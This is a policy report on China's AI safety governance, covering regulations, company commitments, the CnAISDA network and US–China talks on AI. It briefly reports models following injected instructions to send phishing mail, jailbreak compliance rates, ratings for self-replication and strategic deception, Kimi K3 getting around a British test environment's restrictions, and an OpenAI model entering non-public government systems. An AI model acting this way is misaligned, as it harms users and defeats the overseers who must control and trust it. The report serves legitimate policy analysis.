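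| Text | Legal force | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, August 2023 | Binding | Content, data and users' rights |
| Labelling rules, September 2025 | Binding | Marking AI-generated material |
| Basic safety standard, November 2025 | Recommended, but written to support filing | Content and training data |
| Cybersecurity Law amendments, January 2026 | Binding law, but no new duties for AI developers | Security in general |
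| AI companion rules, July 2026 | Binding | Effects on users, especially children |
| Emergency response guidelines, September 2025 | Guidance | Handling incidents |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance | All kinds of AI risk, including loss of control |

The government has also shown that it can define a frontier model in regulation, by setting thresholds in its October 2026 draft export controls. But exceeding a threshold does not trigger a safety test.

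### What the companies have promised

Companies have made some promises that go beyond the law. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium guided by MIIT. The Carnegie Endowment counts 16 signatories, but both Zhang and colleagues and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) give 17.

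The companies agreed to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. These evaluations include red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The companies also promised to manage security vulnerabilities and fix them promptly.

These promises resemble the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 companies from several countries made around the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI were the three Chinese signatories. The Seoul commitments went further, though. Signatories agreed to publish their safety frameworks, set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and explain what they would do if a model reached one. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they couldn't reduce the risk below the threshold.

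The AIIA text has no comparable promise to stop. A company could find a dangerous ability in its model, record it, release the model anyway and still claim to have done the assessment it promised.

By December 2025, none of the three Chinese signatories had published the framework they promised at Seoul, according to Zhang and colleagues. Five of the other 17 signatories had not published theirs either. The Chinese companies did worse, but three is a small sample. The commitments set no penalty for any company that breaks them.

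In July 2025 the new China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) hosted an updated version of the Chinese commitments. Signatories now promised to assess the risk of people abusing AI "in frontier fields". Five companies signed for the first time, but DeepSeek was missing from the second list. Its absence is hard to interpret, because a company can test its models without signing. The South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek had tested whether its models could replicate themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but DeepSeek didn't publish the results.

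Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the AIIA has also organised commitments on AI agents, which 13 companies signed. Companies have reasons to take part that have little to do with safety. CSET found that the state sometimes uses the alliance to choose which companies receive subsidies. A signature therefore shows that a company wants to be on good terms with the alliance, and perhaps that it takes the risks seriously.

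### Who has published thresholds or tests?

The most detailed Chinese risk thresholds come from a state-backed laboratory rather than a leading commercial developer. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework that other developers could adopt. It sets two limits for each type of risk. If a model approaches the lower limit, or yellow line, its developer should add safeguards and oversight before continuing. Crossing the upper limit, or red line, can lead the developer to restrict the model's further development or release.

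One red line for biological risk is a model that makes harmful agents easier to obtain and spread. The developer first predicts a planned model's abilities from the results of smaller models. It then tests the finished model before release with sets of biology questions, such as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, and continues to monitor it afterwards. These tests are easy to run and their results are easy to compare, but they are only indirect evidence of risk, because a model that can answer the questions may not be able to guide someone through the work.

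Only three of 13 Chinese developers in a Concordia survey cited by Zhang and colleagues had published any results from risk evaluations. DeepSeek published some safety tests of R1 in *Nature* in September 2025. The company rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better with DeepSeek's filtering system switched on. But anyone who downloads the weights can run R1 without that system.

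There are signs of more caution in 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) reported in September that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in stages. A staged release gives a developer time to find problems before everyone has the model.

Zhang and colleagues propose using the existing filing system to make such practices compulsory. To complete its filing, each frontier developer would have to submit a safety policy naming the dangerous abilities it will test for, the level at which each becomes serious, and what it will do if a model reaches that level. It would also have to pass tests for catastrophic risk, for which Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests could be a starting point.

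The proposal fits the official Chinese approach to emergencies, which separates prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. A safety policy would help with prevention, and regular tests would provide early warning. California has required large developers to publish and follow such a policy since January 2026. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that companies might under-report what they find and that tests may miss unfamiliar dangers. Their plan would also leave a gap before launch unless regulators extended the filing system to models that companies use only internally.

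### What outside tests have found

The best-known foreign tests come from CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The comparison used 19 benchmarks, some for general ability and others for security and political content.

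One security test measured how easily an attacker could hijack an AI agent by hiding malicious instructions in material it had to read for an ordinary task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model in the study, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. Some sent phishing emails or ran malicious software in the simulated environment.

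In another test, which used a common jailbreak (wording that gets round a model's safeguards), R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. This exposes a weakness in the Chinese standard, because a fixed question bank mostly tests whether a model refuses harmful questions asked plainly, and a model that does so can still comply when someone disguises them.

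CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. Following the party's line on Taiwan helps a model pass Chinese tests but counts against it in American ones, so this result is weak evidence about the models' technical safety.

An independent test of R1 had already produced similar results in January 2025, when researchers at the American networking company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts and all 50 worked. The study recorded success rates of 96 percent against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 26 percent against OpenAI's o1-preview. At least one leading American open-weight model therefore had weak safeguards too. All these results are for models from 2025 or earlier, and newer Chinese models may resist such attacks better.

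Chinese institutions have run their own tests. In a November 2025 report, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, examined 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two of them high risk. One concern was how often people without expertise could get a model to produce complete attack code. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* says this was the first time CAICT had published such results in full.

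Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models against its framework in July 2025, partly with software from Britain's AI safety institute. No model crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for cyberattacks. Most were in the yellow zone for persuading and manipulating people. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory couldn't rule out that most models belonged there too. It also placed some reasoning models in the yellow zone for self-replication and strategic deception.

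Those results went out of date quickly. By August 2026, the risk indices in Concordia's monitor had risen several times over, and multiple models had crossed a key threshold. AI Frontiers considers China's work on evaluations and safeguards far less mature than British and American work. But Chinese researchers now study many of the same risks with similar methods, so developers can't plausibly say that nobody in China knows how to test for them.

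### Would Beijing slow safety work or impose it?

State priorities give companies several reasons to do little about severe risks. The filing system makes them spend effort on keeping answers politically acceptable. The government wants AI to spread quickly and has put innovation first even in its safety framework. Safety tests also compete with training for scarce computing power. AI Frontiers concludes that China puts development and economic growth ahead of frontier safety in both domestic and international policy.

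Political caution may also discourage companies from acting alone. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that developers once had wide latitude over frontier safety but may now hesitate to depart from the party's unspoken norms. A company that publicly called its best model dangerous could embarrass officials who had just praised it. No company is publicly known to have suppressed a result for this reason, but outsiders would be unlikely to hear of it.

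The companies' response so far fits poorly with Nye and Sun's theory of proactive alignment. Xi called for early warning and emergency response in April 2025. If companies had taken this as seriously as the theory implies, many should have published risk thresholds or test results by the end of that year. Instead, they mostly signed general commitments that required very little of them. They may have judged, probably correctly, that Beijing cared more about fast progress.

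The same system changed course quickly in early 2026 in response to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread rapidly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. In February, MIIT warned through its vulnerability database that the agent could take unauthorised actions. In March, the national cybersecurity response team warned that the agent might delete emails and important business data by mistake, and the authorities moved to restrict it in state-owned companies and government agencies. TC260 then drafted a guide to using it safely.

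Restricting OpenClaw in offices the state already controls was fairly easy, but making private developers delay a valuable model is harder. The content rules are a better precedent, because they affected every public chatbot and took effect about nine months after ChatGPT appeared. The companion rules took about seven months from draft to enforcement. Yet more than two years after the party called for an AI safety supervision system, developers still have no binding duty to test for catastrophic risks.

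Beijing therefore has the means to act quickly on severe risks but has not treated them as urgent enough to do so. It could add dangerous-capability tests to the filing process without creating a new agency or passing a comprehensive AI law. But if the Carnegie Endowment is right that Beijing loosens control when China is technologically weak, the widening gap with American models makes such a requirement less likely in the near future. A serious accident involving a Chinese model could change that within weeks.

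## What is the China AI Safety and Development Association, and what can it do?

Several governments have created AI safety institutes, which study the risks of advanced AI and often test models for those risks. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) describes itself as China's counterpart to these institutes. Eight universities, laboratories and state think tanks launched it in February 2025 to represent China in talks with the foreign institutes. It has no known power to make a Chinese developer test a model or delay a release.

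### What's in the name

The organisation's Chinese name translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". "Network" describes it better than "association", because the members remain independent and pool only some of their expertise. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), suggests that the English name may avoid "network" to prevent confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which China had not been able to join.

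The Chinese name also puts development before safety, while the English name reverses the order. Xi Jinping often talks about balancing development with *anquan* (safety or security), so one could expect an official Chinese body to mention both. Singer and colleagues think the English order may stress safety to foreigners while the Chinese order keeps development first at home.

The organisers did not follow this pattern consistently, though. Their English report on the launch, *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, 2025), puts development before safety in its headline and reverses the order in its last paragraph. Hurried translation may explain some of the variation.

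### Rival bids in 2024

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. In July 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, called for a Chinese one.

Local bodies were already competing for the role. A Shanghai institute opened that month, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, opened in September. The Beijing institute shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI" and hosted Britain's AI safety institute for a meeting in October. Writing that November in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, Elmgren and Guest thought both were seeking promotion to national status.

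Zeng also had a national plan. He announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and at the United Nations that September he showed a slide with CnAISDA's current Chinese name. A website under that name had already appeared, but it named no people or organisations. It is unclear whether the official body grew out of Zeng's plan or took only the name.

Elmgren and Guest give three reasons why Beijing hesitated to create an AI safety institute. Institutions were competing for control, copying a British and American idea would look bad for a country that wanted to lead on AI governance, and the other countries' institutes might not admit a Chinese one to their network. The last worry was realistic, since the network's ten initial members met in San Francisco in November 2024 without China, although some Chinese experts joined individual sessions.

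A coalition avoided the need to choose a winner, and it had precedents in Canada, France and India, which had given the work to groups of existing organisations. But CnAISDA's list of members when it launched included neither the Beijing institute nor its Shanghai rival. Zeng took part through his institute at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA's website went online shortly before the Paris AI Action Summit, in English only and with many broken links, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025). The organisation launched publicly on 11 February at an official side event. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University policy scholar, chaired the event and said the organisation would represent China in dialogue with AI safety institutes around the world. More than 150 people registered at the venue.

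The organisers said they had the government's support but did not name a ministry. China's official delegation to the summit, under Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, kept a low profile, according to Geopolitechs, whose author attended several side events.

### The members and their ties to the state

| Member | Tie to the state | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Public university | Many of the leading experts, and CnAISDA's address and telephone number |
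| Peking University | Public university | Research on keeping AI systems under human control |
| Institute of Automation | Part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a national state body | Zeng Yi's research on AI ethics and safety |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Government-backed research centre | Conferences and foreign contacts |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed laboratory | Model testing |
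| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research institute founded by Yao with the city government's support | Helped to organise the Paris launch |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Under the industry ministry, MIIT | Testing, standards and links to companies |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Under MIIT | Unclear, possibly administration |

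None of CnAISDA's members is a private company or a regulator. Its main link to commercial developers is CAICT, which runs the secretariat of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA).

CCID is the oddest member because it has little connection to AI safety. It coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the national semiconductor association, so it may provide similar support to this association. Singer and colleagues also suggest that it may represent the interests of industrial development among the many safety researchers.

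Two of the association's members, CCID and BAAI, could make foreign governments wary. CCID offers testing and other services to the military industry, and the US government put BAAI on its Entity List in March 2025. The listing doesn't forbid conversations with BAAI, but according to AI Frontiers it is likely to discourage American researchers, because the limits on discussing a technical subject like AI are unclear. BAAI has been one of China's main channels to foreign safety researchers. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes BAAI's close involvement in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint warnings.

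### Four people with access to officials

CnAISDA has not announced a director. Its influence depends largely on four people who had ties to the government before it existed.

**Andrew Yao** is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He grew up in Taiwan, studied in the United States and later took Chinese citizenship. Xi sent him a public letter of praise in 2024. That July, Yao told an audience in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that if they did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". A year later he joined a meeting with Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, who sits on the Politburo.

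**Xue Lan** advises the State Council and heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. He also chaired a science ministry advisory body that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to keep AI under human control at all times.

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been CnAISDA's main public spokesperson, although its website did not list her in June 2025. She runs a Tsinghua centre that has long held talks on AI and security with American think tanks. In a newspaper article about the launch, she called for the leading AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. She also defended open-source models, arguing that people can find problems in them more easily. Her position on open-source models fits the business strategy of many Chinese developers but conflicts with the view of Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist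 who leads the International AI Safety Report.

**Zeng Yi** sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy. He has also served on a UN advisory body and warned the Security Council that advanced AI could cause human extinction. His Beijing institute serves the city much as a national institute would serve a country. It developed ForesightSafety Bench, a set of tests that covers AI agents, robots and catastrophic risks. In March 2026 Zeng chaired a discussion of a planned report on frontier AI risks, with Xue among the advisers present, according to the organiser, the World Internet Conference (2026).

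Access doesn't guarantee influence. When the Politburo studied AI in April 2025, Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed it, rather than any of these four. Three months later, Zheng warned publicly that AI in charge of its own training might go beyond what humans can predict and control. If he told the Politburo the same thing, China's leaders heard it from someone outside CnAISDA's leading group.

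### The six proposals

At the Paris launch, CnAISDA presented a short document in English and Chinese, which Singer and colleagues reproduce. It makes six proposals for international cooperation:

1. **A global framework.** The UN would be the central forum, and AI safety institutes would discuss common risks and share good practice. Countries would keep track of the most advanced systems and be able to stop dangerous models from spreading or operating.
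2. **Preventing misuse.** Countries would work together against disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals.
3. **Preventing severe risks.** Scientists and governments would agree on red lines and set early warning thresholds for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. Countries would also spend more on safety research.
4. **Transparency and accountability.** Researchers, companies and governments would share information about safety standards, regulations and technology.
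5. **Technical safeguards.** Countries would build research networks, appoint expert panels to identify and assess risks, and exchange safety tools.
6. **Help for poorer countries.** Leading AI countries would help others with infrastructure, training and testing platforms.

The third proposal matters most for frontier models. The English text calls for early warning thresholds. One such threshold could be a score on a test of hacking ability above which a developer must alert the government. The Chinese text calls only for early warning about dangerous systems, without mentioning thresholds. Both texts call for scientific agreement on red lines.

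The document gives no numbers or deadline for the thresholds and doesn't specify who would set them, so AI Frontiers goes too far in writing that it "establishes" them. The members also didn't promise to apply any thresholds to Chinese models.

The first proposal is ambitious but hard to reconcile with the Chinese practice of publishing model weights. Nobody can withdraw weights once they are published, so stopping dangerous models from spreading would require testing them beforehand, and the document doesn't propose a way to do that.

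### How it compares with the British and American institutes

| | CnAISDA | British AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Network of eight existing institutions | New government body, announced in 2023 | New government body, announced in 2023 and renamed in 2025 |
| Staff and money | None of its own as of October 2025 | £50 million a year at its founding, and over 100 full-time staff by June 2025 | Part of NIST, the US standards agency |
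| Model testing | None known under its own name | Tests for dangerous abilities and safeguards | Tests American and foreign models, including DeepSeek's |
| Main role | International dialogue | Testing, research and international work | Testing, standards and international work |

CnAISDA has no legal power over developers, which is fairly normal. Elmgren and Guest found that, as of November 2024, the EU's AI Office was the only foreign counterpart with regulatory functions. CnAISDA differs more from its counterparts in having no team of its own to run tests. Besides testing, Britain's institute does research, for example on "safety cases", in which a developer makes a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

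In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British test environment, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A British government institute found and publicised this warning sign in one of China's best models, which suggests that China may be missing this kind of public testing.

Several CnAISDA members test models. In the report by Graylin and colleagues, Paul Triolo says he thinks Beijing is building a network of specialised organisations, so foreigners were wrong to look for one Chinese institute. Shanghai AI Laboratory has the strongest technical tools, including OpenCompass, a platform that runs hundreds of language and image tests. Tsinghua and Zeng's Beijing institute do more to define which risks the tests should cover.

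Triolo also points out weaknesses in this arrangement. Shanghai AI Laboratory builds its own models, so it might have to judge its competitors. There is little public evidence that it can demand to see models from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, or that its findings affect regulatory approval.

### What CnAISDA has done since Paris

CnAISDA's first big event in China was a three-hour session on development and safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) says it was the conference's first main session to focus explicitly on AI safety. At the session, Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials.

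At the session, Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the NDRC, China's economic planning agency, said that CnAISDA's members had founded it "with the support of the government". No official had publicly confirmed this before. Singer and colleagues had guessed that the NDRC might be the sponsor, and Huo's speech makes this more likely, although he did not say which agency gave the support.

At the same session, CnAISDA's members issued the updated version of the AIIA's voluntary safety commitments for companies. This is the closest CnAISDA has come to a domestic role, but CAICT did most of the work. CAICT says, in an account republished by Secrss (2025), that it led the project and plans to follow up with the companies through disclosure and testing.

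In October 2025, the Carnegie researchers wrote in AI Frontiers that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. They called it an engagement platform rather than a supervision system.

CnAISDA returned to the Shanghai conference on 18 July 2026 with a closed-door evening meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people attended, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. The organisers' report, the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), describes a more technical agenda than in Paris:

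- Yao presented his Tsinghua team's progress on safety tests and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. He named three main risks: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of people's own thinking.
- Xu Wei, also from Tsinghua, spoke about safety benchmarks.
- Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "maturity model", a scale for judging how well developed an organisation's safety practices are.

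The organisers now say that CnAISDA will promote research on evaluating frontier models and help develop safety standards, as well as represent China abroad. These goals go beyond the role Xue described in Paris. But the list of members is the same, and the tests that Yao and the others presented came from member institutions. Seventeen months after the launch, participants were still discussing what role AI safety research institutions should have.

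### A diplomatic front, a platform or a future regulator?

Sceptics think CnAISDA exists mainly to give China a seat in international meetings. Geopolitechs called it a loose network without a secretariat or executive body, and doubted that it would matter without a clear agenda, authority and resources. The English-only website and the launch in Paris support this view, as does the timing of the launch, three months after the foreign institutes had met without China as a member. Singer and colleagues also think the party backed CnAISDA largely to take part in global discussions.

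That may explain the government's motives, but not the scientists'. Yao, Xue and Zeng had warned about severe risks before CnAISDA existed. In July 2025, Yao, Xue and Fu signed the "Shanghai Consensus", a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety which said that some systems already showed a tendency to undermine their developers' safety controls. If they only wanted to please the government, they could have talked about content security and economic growth, which mattered more to officials. For them, CnAISDA is a way to discuss these dangers with official approval.

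It is harder to show that this platform has changed policy. Singer and colleagues saw possible influence in Xi's remarks at the April 2025 Politburo session. In July 2026 Xi went further and spoke publicly about AI and "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati, writing in DigiChina's forum on the speech, believes this was his first known reference to that risk from AI specifically. But in the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offers an explanation that doesn't involve CnAISDA, which is that as Chinese models approached the frontier, Chinese leaders had more reason to show foreign audiences that they took safety seriously.

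Some researchers hope that CnAISDA will gain real authority. Singer and colleagues think it could eventually lead to government systems for monitoring catastrophic risks. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, also in the DigiChina forum, expects more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. If she is right, CnAISDA might do some of that testing.

So far the government has given this kind of work to other bodies. The internet regulator, the CAC, oversees the official frameworks on loss of control, and in joint guidelines issued in May 2026 it told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by AI agents. In July an MIIT research centre that isn't a CnAISDA member began recruiting companies and experts to build a national safety benchmark (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The benchmark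 will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the existing content standard, so it may not add much testing for catastrophic risks.

CnAISDA is therefore unlikely to become a regulator, though its members have a better chance of working for one. Chinese standards already let developers hire outside assessors, and CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory have the experience to do this work. CnAISDA could help them agree on methods and explain the results to foreign institutes, while the CAC or MIIT would keep the power to block a model.

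### Has China's new international organisation displaced it?

One prediction is that the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026, will displace CnAISDA. WAICO has the advantage of being an organisation of governments, with a permanent headquarters and Xi's personal backing. The two could also overlap. One contributor to an expert survey by CEIAS (2026), a European think tank on Asia, suggests that WAICO might encourage stricter safety testing and wider use of safety standards.

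WAICO had not replaced CnAISDA by summer 2026. CnAISDA held its Shanghai meeting two days after WAICO's founding ceremony, and the organisers said CnAISDA would keep representing China in exchanges with foreign safety institutes. WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance in August, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). It concentrates on helping developing countries, and no major Western democracy has joined. Britain and the United States, which have the most experience in testing frontier models, would therefore still need another counterpart in China.

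## How does state alignment affect China's part in international safety talks?

CnAISDA represents China in meetings with foreign AI safety institutes, but others speak for China in most international talks on AI. Officials negotiate with other governments, scholars meet foreign scientists unofficially, and a few companies have made their own international commitments.

| Kind of talks | Examples | Who speaks for China | What they can promise |
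|---|---|---|---|
| Between governments | AI summits, the UN, the US–China dialogue | Vice premiers and ministries | New rules, warnings to other governments, treaties |
| Between experts | The International Dialogues on AI Safety | Senior scholars, several of whom advise the government | Nothing binding, though they can take ideas to officials |
| Between companies | The Seoul safety commitments | Single developers, such as Zhipu | Their own conduct |

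State alignment makes these categories hard to separate. Several of the scholars hold official advisory posts, and the companies need government approval to launch chatbots and import chips. Foreign participants in all of these talks have to guess how much their Chinese counterparts are speaking for themselves.

Companies are the least active Chinese participants in international safety talks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend, so the Western developers were discussing safety with people who didn't build China's commercial models.

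### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

Britain invited China to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, although some British politicians objected. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation. China signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the EU, agreeing that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. On the second day, Britain gathered a smaller group of governments and companies that did not include China, and this group backed government testing of new models before release.

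At the Seoul summit in May 2024, China attended the ministers' session but did not sign the statement in which 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks. The Chinese company Zhipu signed the separate company commitments, which also called for thresholds, so it promised something its government had not endorsed. Zhipu may have acted on its own, or officials may have been happy to let a company make a promise that did not bind the state.

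The positions reversed in Paris in February 2025, when China signed the summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI and the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech against excessive regulation and against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments. The statement contained little about catastrophic risks, so China gave up almost nothing by signing it.

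China was not part of the more demanding agreements between governments at Bletchley and Seoul. At Bletchley, Britain decided who joined the smaller group, while in Seoul China seems to have chosen to stay out.

### What the expert dialogues asked for

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have produced much more specific proposals than the summits. They bring together senior scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell and CnAISDA's Andrew Yao. The participants sign a joint statement after each meeting:

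| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, Britain, October 2023 | Compulsory registration of models above a set level of capability, and at least a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Plans for AI emergencies, proof of safety from developers, and research on how countries could verify each other's claims |
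| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurances from developers before deployment, and red lines that countries can verify |

The Beijing red lines are the most concrete of these proposals. Under them, no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction;
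- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm; or
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines.

The other red lines depend on the last one, because a model that can hide its abilities could pass every other test. But words such as "unduly" and "substantially" leave a lot to the tester's judgment. The signatories had no way to enforce the lines, and neither the Chinese nor the American government has made them law.

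Chinese signatories such as Xue Lan and Fu Ying have unusually good access to officials. CnAISDA's proposals in Paris closely followed the dialogues and also included red lines.

It is harder to show that the dialogues changed Chinese policy. The cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, mentioned models that copy themselves in February 2024, a month before the Beijing meeting, so that meeting can't have introduced the idea. Chinese experts may have raised it with officials earlier, or the committee may have read the same foreign research.

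### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has more control over the agenda in the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it at Shanghai's annual AI conference in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. No major Western democracy has joined. China has presented WAICO mainly as a way to help developing countries share in AI's benefits, and also wants members to coordinate their rules and technical standards.

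WAICO is separate from the UN, though China describes the two as compatible. In September 2026, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether talks with the United States would be enough to govern AI globally. Guo answered that the UN should be the "main channel", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The UN has a scientific panel on AI and an annual governance dialogue open to every country, so WAICO could duplicate some of this work.

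China took a similar approach with the International Organization for Mediation, a body for settling disputes. It opened the founding treaty for signature in Hong Kong in 2025 and again said the new body would complement the UN. In both cases China gained an organisation on its own territory, whose members mostly welcome its leadership, while still supporting the UN in principle.

State alignment gives China something to offer WAICO's members. Chinese companies publish cheap open-weight models, and the commerce ministry has promised members easier access to restricted Chinese technology for joint projects and training. Members could use this relationship to ask for safety test results, but a country that mainly wants affordable AI has little reason to press its supplier for them. WAICO also can't settle anything between China and the United States, whose companies build nearly all the most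 capable models.

### From the May summit to September's agreement

The two governments had talked about AI before 2026. Their officials held a formal dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue had no second round before Biden left office.

The US and Chinese governments do not seem to have published a detailed agreement on AI from Trump's May 2026 summit in Beijing. In July, though, Lin Jian of the Chinese foreign ministry told reporters that China was ready to carry out the leaders' "important consensus" on AI.

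By early September, officials were planning formal talks on AI risks, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading for the United States. They would be the first formal talks devoted to AI in Trump's second term, according to a Reuters report relayed in the Chinese press. When journalists asked about the plans, China's foreign ministry said only that the two sides were in communication.

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend of 19 and 20 September and afterwards announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes his reasoning that the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency". Xinhua reported only that they had discussed issues "relating to AI".

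Four days later, the Chinese commerce ministry called this the first US–China dialogue on AI. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), it took place as part of the eighth round of trade talks. Economic officials therefore spoke for China, rather than the internet regulator or the scientists who study loss of control. Bessent's leading role gave the American side a similar weakness.

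Linking AI to trade helped start the talks, since He and Bessent were already meeting regularly. But it also means that a new tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks even if neither side had any complaint about them, and the leaders have extended their trade truce only until 10 January 2027.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The leaders agreed to establish a regular AI dialogue and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The two countries would also sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

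### Two versions of one agreement

The White House published its account late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the main American wording. The Chinese wording comes from the foreign ministry and from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a short news alert. The table also includes later remarks by each side.

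| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Discuss the risks and benefits of SI | Discuss the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
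| Testing before release | Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices | Not listed in the public summary |
| Human control | Bessent: humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Xi: AI must always remain under human control |

The September texts match on almost everything except the name for AI. The White House wrote that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. When a reporter asked about this, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it respected the American wording, and Chinese officials kept saying "AI". Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and if Washington had meant that, the channel would cover very few incidents.

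A bigger problem is that neither text defines what counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what either side should do after receiving a warning. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

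Two cases from 2026 show how hard the definition will be. During an internal exercise in June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened individual patients' records. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British test environment. In both cases, a model went where it should not have, but a channel between Washington and Beijing might have carried neither, because Australia most needed a warning after the first and a British institute discovered the second.

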